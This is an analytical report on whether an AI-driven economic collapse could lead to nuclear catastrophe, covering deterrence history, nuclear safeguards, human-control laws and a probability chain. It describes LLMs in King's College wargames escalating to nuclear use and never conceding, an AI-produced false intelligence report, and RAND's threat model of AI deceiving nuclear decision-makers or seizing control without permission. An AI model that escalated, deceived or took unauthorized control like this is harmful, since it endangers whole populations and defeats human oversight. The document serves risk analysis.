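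In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which they knew or suspected had nuclear weapons. On the second day, with Syrian tanks advancing on the Golan Heights, Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, reportedly suggested preparing the weapons for possible use. According to an adviser's account published decades later, Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. The attackers wanted back the land they had lost in 1967 and probably never meant to destroy Israel. Later that month the Soviet Union threatened to send troops to Egypt and the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, but the alarm passed within days.

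India and Pakistan both limited the fighting at Kargil in 1999. India's government ordered its pilots not to cross the line dividing Kashmir, even though this made it harder to bomb Pakistani supply routes. Pakistan pretended that the men on the mountains weren't its soldiers. In May 2025 both countries went further. India bombed targets deep inside Pakistan, and on 10 May it hit an air base near Rawalpindi, a short distance from the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. This was close to the danger Posen had described. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire that day, as American diplomats pressed them to stop.

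The war in Ukraine is the largest and longest test. Russia has threatened nuclear use repeatedly since 2022, and in 2024 Ukrainian troops captured part of its Kursk region. The danger was probably greatest in the autumn of 2022. American intelligence analysts reportedly thought the chance of nuclear use might rise to 50 percent or more if the Russian front collapsed and Ukraine threatened to retake Crimea. Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson in good order and the front held, so nobody knows what Putin would have done if it had collapsed and Crimea had been threatened.

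The record strongly suggests that wars between nuclear powers don't usually turn nuclear, but five conflicts are too few to show that the risk is small. Even if each had a 10 percent chance of turning nuclear, there would have been a 59 percent chance that none of them did.

### What explains the record

Deterrence explains much of how these wars were fought. India's orders to its pilots in 1999 and NATO's refusal to send troops to Ukraine both make sense as attempts to avoid nuclear retaliation. Deterrence also explains why the countries that attacked nuclear powers generally wanted a piece of territory rather than the whole country.

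Deterrence explains much less about why countries haven't used nuclear weapons against opponents that lack them. North Vietnam couldn't have retaliated against an American nuclear attack, nor could Afghan rebels have retaliated against a Soviet one. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes such restraint partly to a belief that using nuclear weapons is morally unacceptable. A less flattering explanation is that nuclear weapons are not much use against guerrillas, and both superpowers would have lost allies by using them.

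Public opinion doesn't look like a strong barrier either. In a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, about 60 percent of Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million Iranian civilians, if the alternative was a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 Americans. The nuclear taboo, if it is real, probably depends more on leaders and their advisers than on voters, which is a concern if economic misery puts more extreme leaders in power.

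The Cuban missile crisis shows the role of luck most clearly. On 27 October 1962 American destroyers dropped small explosives near a Soviet submarine to force it to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it, though witnesses disagree about how close the captain came to firing. Neither government had planned this confrontation or knew about it at the time, so neither can take credit for how it ended.

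The three explanations have different implications for an AI-driven collapse. Deterrence should last as long as a state can still retaliate. Restraint might not last if a more reckless leader takes office or a weak army leaves a leader few alternatives to nuclear weapons. If the collapse led to more wars, there would be more crises in which luck could fail.

### The King's College simulations

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, led to headlines about AI models that wanted to start nuclear wars. In each game, two large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, played the leaders of nuclear-armed rivals. The three models tested were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

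Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both players moved at the same time. Once a player reached the nuclear options, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance each turn of replacing the player's choice with a more extreme one, and the rival could not tell that this was an accident.

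The figure that made the news was 95 percent, or 20 of the 21 games, but accounts differ on what it refers to. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for nuclear threats, while Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* uses it for games in which at least one player used a tactical nuclear weapon. The paper gives the same figure for games in which both players made nuclear signals and for games in which at least one reached the level that Payne calls tactical use.

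Even the second count probably overstates how often a weapon exploded, because Payne's category covers everything from a single tactical strike upwards on his scale, and two of the higher rungs are threats to destroy cities. He notes three occasions when a player made such a threat before anyone had used a weapon. If these were three separate games and nobody used a weapon later in any of them, the share with actual use would still be 17 in 21, or 81 percent. All-out attacks were much rarer, with three in total. Gemini chose one deliberately, and the accident rule caused the other two, both by GPT-5.2.

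Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2, which reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of the six games it played without a deadline and in all eight games with one. No model chose even a symbolic concession in any game, although eight of the 30 options were concessions or withdrawals. Payne told Axios that the models are "sanguine" about crossing the nuclear threshold (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

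A government that plans to ask a model for advice in a crisis would be unwise to ignore these results, but they are weak evidence about how governments themselves behave, partly because of the game's rules. The player who escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves. Threats against cities earned little until someone had used a nuclear weapon, so players had a reason to use one. A player could win with an all-out attack if the other didn't launch one on the same turn. Nuclear strikes weakened the armies on both sides, but civilian deaths didn't count toward the score.

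The instructions also pushed the models towards nuclear use. In one scenario, they read that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". In another, they read that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national destruction. Both scenarios had deadlines, so we can't separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story, as Payne acknowledges.

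People didn't play the same game, so the models' results have no human baseline. Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. That suggests models are a poor substitute for officials. Real leaders also have families in the cities that an enemy would destroy, while a model has nothing at stake in a simulated war. In 1969 and 1973, leaders had several chances to escalate and found reasons not to.

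### The false report about a Chinese ship

An incident during the 2026 war with Iran is better evidence of how AI could mislead a government. CNN reported in September that a false intelligence report, prepared using AI, had circulated in the US military that spring (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military made plans to intercept the ship.

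The claim was false. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, the format commanders are used to trusting. Nothing in the report showed them that a chatbot had supplied its central claim.

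Four people told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the intelligence more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

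People caught the mistake, but only at the last moment. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* cites intelligence experts who say that the American government has no single standard for checking what its AI tools produce. In the same war, checking failed altogether at least once, when the military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school, as The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had helped bring AI into the military, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence.

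One of CNN's sources claimed that the ship report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes further and argues that the incident could have led to human extinction, and that it deserves more attention than AI systems with bad intentions. Extinction was possible, but the argument skips many steps between the incident and that outcome. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious and demanded an apology, but there was no fighting. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than that inspection, especially if Chinese sailors had died, but China would still have had many ways to respond without using force.

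The Yinhe case also shows that governments can be wrong about a ship's cargo without AI. AI can make such mistakes more frequent and harder to spot. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which people relied on an AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. An economic collapse could add to the problem, because a government short of money has a strong reason to replace analysts with software, and some of those analysts might have asked where the report came from.

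### Human judgement under pressure

The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security researcher Herbert Lin doubted that people could make good nuclear decisions before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. In *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (2020), they argue that human minds developed to deal with small, immediate dangers. People feel strongly about one victim but hardly more strongly about a million, which Slovic calls psychic numbing. The American survey about Iran fits this fairly well, because raising the number of dead civilians from 100,000 to 2 million hardly changed how many people approved. Slovic and Lin also argue that people under pressure tend to think quickly and put a single goal, such as national security, ahead of everything else, and that social media gives leaders less time to reflect and more reasons to be angry.

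The defence analyst P. W. Singer worries more about people starting a nuclear war than about AI doing so. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he argues that no government will let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Politicians trust their own judgement too much to give up the most important decision of their lives, and dictators are even less willing to share power. Militaries also have little use for AI in choosing nuclear targets, because most are large and planners picked them long ago. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions.

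He thinks AI also raises the risk of nuclear war in other ways. Governments in an AI race feel less secure the more they spend, because each fears falling behind permanently. AI can mislead them through deliberate deception or its own errors, or because they overestimate what it can do. New missiles that steer around radar could also leave leaders only a few minutes to respond. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, makes a related point in Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). He says simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, which could make them doubt a true report as well as believe a false one.

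Singer is probably right that no leader will hand over the decision. He adds that leaders wouldn't blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement, but the ship incident suggests this is limited reassurance, because the commanders followed a report without knowing that a chatbot had shaped it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns of this kind of false confidence. It recommends that governments examine the AI in both nuclear systems and the conventional sensors and intelligence systems that inform nuclear decisions. If Slovic and Lin are right about how people think under pressure, a leader with minutes to decide is unlikely to ask where each claim came from.

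Horowitz is more cautious about whether AI makes nuclear war more likely. He examines strategic stability, in which no state feels pressure to attack first, so war happens only if somebody deliberately chooses it. He points out that militaries have only begun to use AI in nuclear systems, so there isn't enough evidence to measure its effect. Fear of accidents could even make militaries more careful.

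In his account, people at first expect too much of a new technology and stop looking for its mistakes, which researchers call automation bias. Later the technology may become better than people believe, and they ignore warnings they should trust. A missile-warning program would be especially risky in the early period. Its makers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there have been no real nuclear missile attacks, and an enemy might find ways to fool it. If an air force then cut the number of officers on watch, there might be no one to doubt the next alarm as Petrov did.

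Horowitz expects a state's choices about AI to depend mostly on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A confident state has no need to take risks with AI, but one that fears losing its weapons may automate its warning and response to save time. This reasoning applies fairly directly to economic collapse, though he doesn't discuss it. A nuclear power that could no longer afford to keep submarines at sea would have more reason to rely on cheap software and less money to test it.

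## What nuclear safeguards prevent and what they do not

A nuclear weapon has to work whenever the right person orders its use, and it must never go off at any other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), because measures that serve one aim often hurt the other. A lock that stops a thief from setting off a bomb will also stop a loyal crew if the code doesn't reach them.

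Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the 1970s, said the US Air Force had set the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that a missing code could never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using that code.

Feaver distinguishes two ways of controlling nuclear weapons. Under assertive control, political leaders keep the codes and sometimes the warheads away from the officers who would fire the weapons. Under delegative control, officers can fire on their own in some circumstances, such as when an attack has killed the leadership. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower gave some American commanders this authority in advance. A government will prefer assertive control if it distrusts its army and delegative control if it expects a surprise attack. In an economic collapse, a government might have both fears.

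### From warning to launch

The United States publishes more than any other country about how it would launch its weapons. If Russia fired intercontinental missiles, American satellites would detect the heat of their engines within about a minute, and ground radars would detect the missiles several minutes later. Officers at NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command, would compare the satellite and radar data and judge whether the attack was real. The satellites and radars rely on different signals, so sunlight that triggers a false alarm from an infrared satellite shouldn't also trigger one from a radar.

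Waiting for the radars takes time. The missiles would need about 30 minutes to arrive. If radar confirmation takes 10 of those and sending and carrying out an order takes another 5, the president has at most 15 minutes left, including the time it takes to find and brief him. He needs to hurry only if he wants to fire the land-based missiles before they are hit, because their silos are in known places. Submarines at sea can wait. Even so, Congress has since fiscal 2017 barred the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 land-based missiles, and the defence act for fiscal 2026 wrote that minimum into the permanent US Code, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*

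The US president can order a nuclear strike without the agreement of his advisers or Congress. He would speak to his military advisers by phone or video and choose from prepared options, which an aide carries in a briefcase. He would then identify himself with a code from a card he keeps with him. An officer at a command centre, such as the one in the Pentagon, would check the code and send the order to the launch crews.

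A launch order is a short coded message. In a missile launch centre, two officers compare its codes with sealed ones kept in a safe. If the codes match, they enter an unlock code and turn their launch keys at the same moment. The keys are too far apart for one person to turn both. Normally a crew in a second launch centre has to do the same. On a submarine, several people take part, and the crew needs a code from outside the vessel to open the safe that holds a key. Bombs carried by aircraft have coded locks, called permissive action links, which disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses.

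Each weapon also contains devices meant to stop an accidental explosion. Some block the firing circuit until the weapon senses the conditions of a real attack, such as the acceleration of a missile in flight. Designers improved these devices after accidents like the one at Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, when a bomber broke up in the air and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One bomb went through most of its arming steps as it fell. A government engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

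The two types of sensor reduce the chance that a false warning reaches the president. The president's card stops an impostor from ordering a launch, and the codes and keys stop a crew from firing without an order. But once the president has given a genuine order, every later safeguard is meant to ensure that the crews carry it out.

### Russia, China, Pakistan and North Korea

Much less is known about other countries' safeguards, and their governments have a reason to exaggerate them. In Russia, the president shares the nuclear command system with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, as the 1991 coup showed. The General Staff can send launch orders directly to missiles, so Russia relies heavily on the discipline of its senior officers.

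Russia also has a back-up system called Perimeter. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the link to the General Staff was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that broadcast the order to fire. Perimeter could make a mistaken war less likely, because a leader who knows that Russia could retaliate after his death has less reason to act on a doubtful warning. But it would leave the decision to officers who could not ask anyone what had happened.

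An order to use China's nuclear weapons would come from the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping heads. For decades China stored most of its warheads separately from its missiles. This is a strong safeguard against theft by a missile crew and against launching on a false alarm, since nobody can launch within minutes. China now has missile submarines and hundreds of new silos, and the US Defense Department reports that China is developing the ability to fire after a warning but before enemy missiles land. If so, China is giving up some of this safety for a better chance of retaliating.

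Pakistan is also believed to store its warheads apart from their missiles and aircraft. A committee chaired by the prime minister has formal authority over them, while a military body, the Strategic Plans Division, manages them day to day. Pakistani officials say the weapons have coded locks and no one person can arm them, but outsiders can't check this. In a war with India, the army would have to fit warheads to its short-range Nasr missiles and move them towards the front. The weapons would therefore lose some of their protection just as the risk of nuclear use rose.

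North Korea has revealed almost nothing about the locks or codes on its nuclear weapons. A law it passed in September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of its nuclear forces and provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. The strike provision may be a bluff to deter attempts to kill Kim. If it isn't, officers who lost contact with him during a civil conflict would have to decide whether an enemy had caused the silence.

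### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack got into NORAD's live warning system, and screens at its headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellite and radar data, which showed no attack, and called off the alert after about six minutes.

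The safeguard worked because the sensors were independent of the computer showing the attack. NORAD built a separate testing site to prevent the same mistake. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip made the displays show missiles that didn't exist. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had again detected nothing.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was worse in one respect, because the sensor was wrong. A Soviet satellite registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the heat of a missile engine. The computer reported one launch and then four more, with high confidence. Petrov, the officer who reported a malfunction, later explained that he doubted an American attack would begin with only five missiles, that the satellite system was new, and that the ground radars hadn't confirmed anything. Most of his decision time passed before the radars could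 have detected any missiles.

Petrov's decision may not have been the only thing that prevented a war. His superiors would also have wanted confirmation, and Podvig argues that Soviet commanders didn't plan to fire on a satellite warning alone. But all these alarms reached people who expected no attack that day.

A second sensor system protects much less against false alarms if it can fail for the same reason as the first. As a rough example, if each of two systems gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will give one on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years. But if a shared fault, such as a corrupted software update, also affects both on one day in 10,000, they will agree on a false attack about once every 27 years. Making each system's independent errors ten times rarer would hardly change that figure.

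AI could introduce a shared fault of this kind. If a government used the same model to interpret satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted messages, one flaw in the model could produce all three reports, and the government might believe they were independent.

### Sagan on safety and organisations

Scott Sagan of Stanford University tested two theories of accidents against the American nuclear record in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The first is that organisations can run dangerous technology with almost no serious accidents if their leaders value safety, train people well and provide back-ups. The second, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, is that accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct an error. American nuclear forces had plenty of money and strict discipline, so they should have been a strong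 case for the first theory. Sagan instead found many near misses, which the armed forces had often played down.

Several nuclear safety incidents happened during the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters, believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights. In Montana, the Air Force was rushing its first Minuteman missiles into service before the second launch centre was ready, and crews improvised a way around the rule that two centres had to agree to a launch.

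Sagan argues that adding back-ups can make a system less safe. An extra alarm can itself be wired wrongly, and people who know that a colleague will check their work may check less carefully themselves. In August 2007, airmen at Minot in North Dakota loaded six nuclear cruise missiles onto a bomber by mistake and flew them to Louisiana. Several people were supposed to check the missiles for nuclear warheads, but none did so properly. For about a day and a half, nobody knew that the warheads were missing.

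His evidence doesn't show that a nuclear accident is likely in any given year. No nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident or without authorization, and defenders of the optimistic theory can fairly count every near miss as a success for a safeguard. But most of these errors happened in a rich country with well-paid crews. We would expect more errors in a country where crews had gone months without pay, and that country would have less money to fix what went wrong.

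### An order from the president

Nuclear safeguards work best against thieves, disloyal officers and technical faults. They protect much less against a leader who has the legal authority to use nuclear weapons and decides to do so. In the economic argument, the main danger is such a leader, whether desperate or misinformed.

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that an order to launch came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. His question was reasonable, but crews who stopped to judge each order would weaken deterrence, since an enemy might gamble that they would refuse. The system checks who gave the order but leaves the president to judge whether it is sensible.

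Officials have sometimes tried to add an informal check. In 1974, when President Nixon was drinking heavily and close to resigning, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to consult him before acting on any unusual order from the White House, though he had no clear legal power to block one. In 2017 Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led US Strategic Command, told a Senate committee that officers must refuse an illegal order. When a senator asked what would happen if a president insisted, Kehler said he didn't know.

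An officer is more likely to refuse a launch order that comes when there is no crisis, because he has reason to suspect that something is wrong. During a large war, the same order might look lawful and even expected. The vice president and a majority of the cabinet can remove an American president's powers if they judge him unfit, but to stop a launch they would have to agree within the minutes the system allows.

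A misinformed leader is harder still to guard against. The codes confirm that an order came from the president, but they don't check the information he based it on. Shanahan, writing for the Arms Control Association, notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command and control systems, and that an enormous number of ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence programs feed into them. In 2025 he found no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he considered its use in neighbouring systems "all but certain". A president could then act on an AI's mistake without anyone in the room knowing AI was involved.

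Shanahan recommends that American leaders require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI (AI that produces text or images) in assessments that support nuclear planning. This would have helped with the false report about the Chinese ship. But analysts can disclose only the AI use they know about. If an analyst relied on an earlier report that was based on a chatbot's summary, they might not know there was anything to disclose.

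### RAND's extinction report

The most detailed study of whether AI could get past nuclear safeguards is RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, and did not consider whether it would want to.

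The RAND report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, considers three ways AI could cause nuclear use. First, a government could deliberately include AI in its nuclear decision-making. Second, AI could deceive the people with authority over the weapons, perhaps through propaganda that persuaded them a strike was necessary or through false technical data, such as a fake radar signal. Third, AI could take control without permission, most likely through computer networks and at a time when safeguards had weakened.

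The team's finding that safeguards prevent this at present holds only while AI stays out of the decision chain and can't break into it. If the chain begins with the president's conference, AI was still outside it in 2025, according to Shanahan. The finding is less reassuring if the chain begins with the analysts who decide what the president hears, because the false ship report suggests that AI has already entered at least the conventional part of that chain.

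On extinction, the team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints". In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. Humans are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

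The RAND team set an extremely high bar for extinction. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually rebuild the species. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* that more than 5 billion people could starve after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. Their estimate assumes that burning cities would send a lot of soot into the upper atmosphere, an assumption some scientists dispute. If the estimate is right, about 3 billion people would survive, so the RAND team would not count the war as an extinction.

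The RAND report also qualifies its conclusion with a warning that survivors of a societal collapse would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster, so the risk of extinction could be high even if the first disaster left enough people alive.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks, criticised the study in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It argues that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone directly. In 1940 the Netherlands, with 9 million people, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150, and the group argues that an AI that gained control in a similar way could kill the remaining people later. This is a serious objection to RAND's general conclusion, but it doesn't affect the economic argument, in which no AI is trying to take control.

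The group's more relevant point here is that the report treats deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, and rules them out as extinction threats only because a nuclear winter probably wouldn't kill everyone. Readers who take the study as evidence that AI can't contribute to a nuclear war have therefore misread it. Vermeer's team also concluded that extinction was implausible unless somebody deliberately sought it, but a desperate government would be trying to survive.

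### Laws and promises about human control

In December 2024 the United States adopted its first law on AI and nuclear weapons, Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, US policy is that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section names three safeguards: the working of the weapons, checks on whether messages from commanders are authentic, and the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision.

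Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by an advocacy group that helped to draft the section, claims that the section ensures final authorisation stays under human control. The text is weaker than that, because it contains only an opinion of Congress and a statement of policy, with no penalty, inspection or deadline. The opinion also supports using AI to improve the security of early-warning networks, though with particular care. Even if read strictly, the section would not prevent a president from making a terrible decision himself, since it protects the process by which people carry out his decision.

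The month before, President Biden and Xi Jinping had met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Singer argues that this was easy to agree on because neither man would have considered the alternative. The agreement isn't binding, and neither country can inspect the other's command systems to check compliance. It may still help if it makes each government less afraid that the other has automated its response. Shanahan warns that even the perception of automation could be destabilising.

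France, Britain and the United States had made a broader promise at the United Nations in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could cover the intelligence and warnings that reach a leader. Shanahan points out that the State Department drafted similar wording for a later international declaration on military AI, but that the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

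Governments also haven't agreed on what human control means. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about national positions or about terms such as "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop". The first usually means that a person has to approve each action, and the second means that a person can step in to stop one. A leader with two minutes to accept or reject a computer's recommendation would count as in the loop but might have no real chance to question it.

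Congress has since paid more attention to military AI in general. The defence act for fiscal 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many meant to speed up its adoption (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026, *The NDAA*). For fiscal 2027, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). The House passed its own version, which includes a programme for reporting AI failures in the Defense Department, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026. An attempt to open debate in the Senate had failed eight days earlier, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged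 Congress to include robust limits.

The reporting programme might do more to reduce the risk of a misinformed leader than the pledges on launch decisions, because it would help the military learn how often its AI tools are wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent reviews and audit logs (records of what a system did and who used it) for AI in systems close to nuclear ones. The logs would be most useful before a crisis, since nobody would have time to read them during one.

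A different kind of law would deal with the deliberate order. Some members of Congress have repeatedly proposed requiring a president to get a declaration of war from Congress before using nuclear weapons first, but Congress has never passed such a law. Opponents worry that it would weaken the protection the United States offers its allies. It also wouldn't cover a president who wrongly believed that enemy missiles were already on their way, because he would think he was retaliating.

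### Which safeguards would decay in a collapse

The locks inside a weapon, called permissive action links, would last longest. A thief would still need the code years after the government had stopped paying its guards. Neglect also tends to make weapons fail rather than explode. Many warheads use tritium, a radioactive gas that decays by half in about 12 years. If a bankrupt government stopped replacing it, about a quarter would be gone after five years, and some weapons might no longer work as designed. This wouldn't make an accident more likely, but leaders who doubted their weapons might feel less secure in a crisis.

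The two-person rule depends much more on people being paid. It works because two people are unlikely to be disloyal in the same way at the same time. If both have gone unpaid for months and have hungry families, they share a motive and are no longer independent checks on each other. The same is true of guards who share a grievance. Soviet and Russian nuclear custody weakened in several of these ways in the 1990s.

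Warning systems and communications both need constant maintenance, but their failures have different effects. Losing a warning satellite removes a check on false alarms, while losing a communications line mostly stops orders from getting through. The latter serves the aim that weapons are never used without authorization, at the expense of the aim that they can always be used when ordered. The danger is that a government expecting to lose contact with its forces may give commanders permission to fire on their own, and that permission would remain in force during a coup or a civil war.

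For the United States these costs are small. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that modernising nuclear command, communications and early warning would cost $79 billion over ten years. That is about $8 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of the $1.35 trillion that a one-fifth fall in wages would add to the annual deficit. A poorer state would find these systems harder to afford, but it would probably fund its nuclear forces first, as North Korea did with its army during the famine.

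Funding for nuclear safeguards can't settle who has the authority to order a launch. When a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in March 1981, hospital staff cut off his clothes, and the FBI took them as evidence, along with his nuclear code card. The vice president was on a plane, and for a few hours officials were confused about who could give orders, but everyone agreed on who the president was. If two people claimed the office after a disputed election or a coup, the officers who check the codes would have to choose between them. A dispute over command could also arise in North Korea, where Kim Jong Un has not publicly named a successor, or in Pakistan, where the army has often removed the civilians who were formally in command.

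A government worried about these risks could, at little expense, take the warheads off its missiles and store them under its most reliable guards. A launch would then take hours or days, so a false alarm or a stolen code would be much less dangerous. But the government would need fairly good relations with its rivals, because a storage site is an easy target. Gorbachev could pull back his tactical weapons in 1991 partly because he didn't expect the United States to attack.

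## How probable the whole chain is

No published estimate appears to cover the whole chain from AI-driven economic collapse to nuclear catastrophe. We can still work out what one would have to include and which parts are most uncertain.

### Multiplying the links

The probability that every link holds is the probability of the first link multiplied by the conditional probability of each later one. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened, which a vertical bar stands for here:

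P(chain) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5)

The probability for link 5 is the chance of nuclear use in a large war that grew out of an economic collapse. This chance may be higher or lower than in other wars.

The table gives an example for the next 20 years, and all its inputs are invented. A global catastrophe here means that nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people. The last column shows how the result changes when one link's value varies across its range while the others stay at their central values.

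| Link | Central value | Range | Chance of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causes an economic collapse | 10% | 1–30% | 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 13,000 |
| 2. States become fragile | 50% | 30–80% | 1 in 67,000 to 1 in 25,000 |
| 3. States go to war | 10% | 2–30% | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 13,000 |
| 4. The war grows and draws in a nuclear power | 25% | 10–50% | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000 |
| 5. A state uses a nuclear weapon | 10% | 2–40% | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
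| 6. At least 10 million people die | 20% | 5–50% | 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 16,000 |

The central values give the whole chain a probability of 1 in 40,000. Doubling the probability of any one link doubles the result, so the links we know least about matter most. In this example, those are links 1, 5 and 3, whose highest values are 30, 20 and 15 times their lowest. The range for link 5 is wide because few conflicts provide evidence about it. Link 2 matters least because a collapse this deep would strain most governments and its plausible values are closer together.

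The chance of the whole chain is about 1 in 170 million if every link is given its lowest probability, and about 1 in 140 if every link is given its highest. That range is too wide to be useful as a forecast, but the calculation shows where better evidence would help.

### The risk that a collapse adds

The product also counts some wars that would have happened anyway. If India and Pakistan fought over Kashmir two years after an AI-driven collapse, all six links might hold even though the collapse had nothing to do with the war. A more useful quantity is the added risk:

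added risk = P(collapse) × [P(nuclear war | collapse) − P(nuclear war | no collapse)]

Suppose the chance of nuclear war over 20 years is 2 percent without a collapse and 3 percent with one, and the chance of a collapse is 10 percent. The added risk is then 10 percent of 1 percentage point, or 1 in 1,000, which raises the overall chance of nuclear war from 2 to 2.1 percent. This added risk covers every way a collapse could lead to nuclear war, including ones outside the six links, such as a peacetime false alarm that a bankrupt government can't check.

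The added risk can also be negative. If a collapse left armies too poor to fight and cut the chance of nuclear war to 1.5 percent, the overall risk would fall slightly.

We can't determine from history which case is right. To distinguish reliably between a 2 percent risk and a 3 percent risk by counting wars, we would need nearly 4,000 collapses and as many comparable periods without a collapse.

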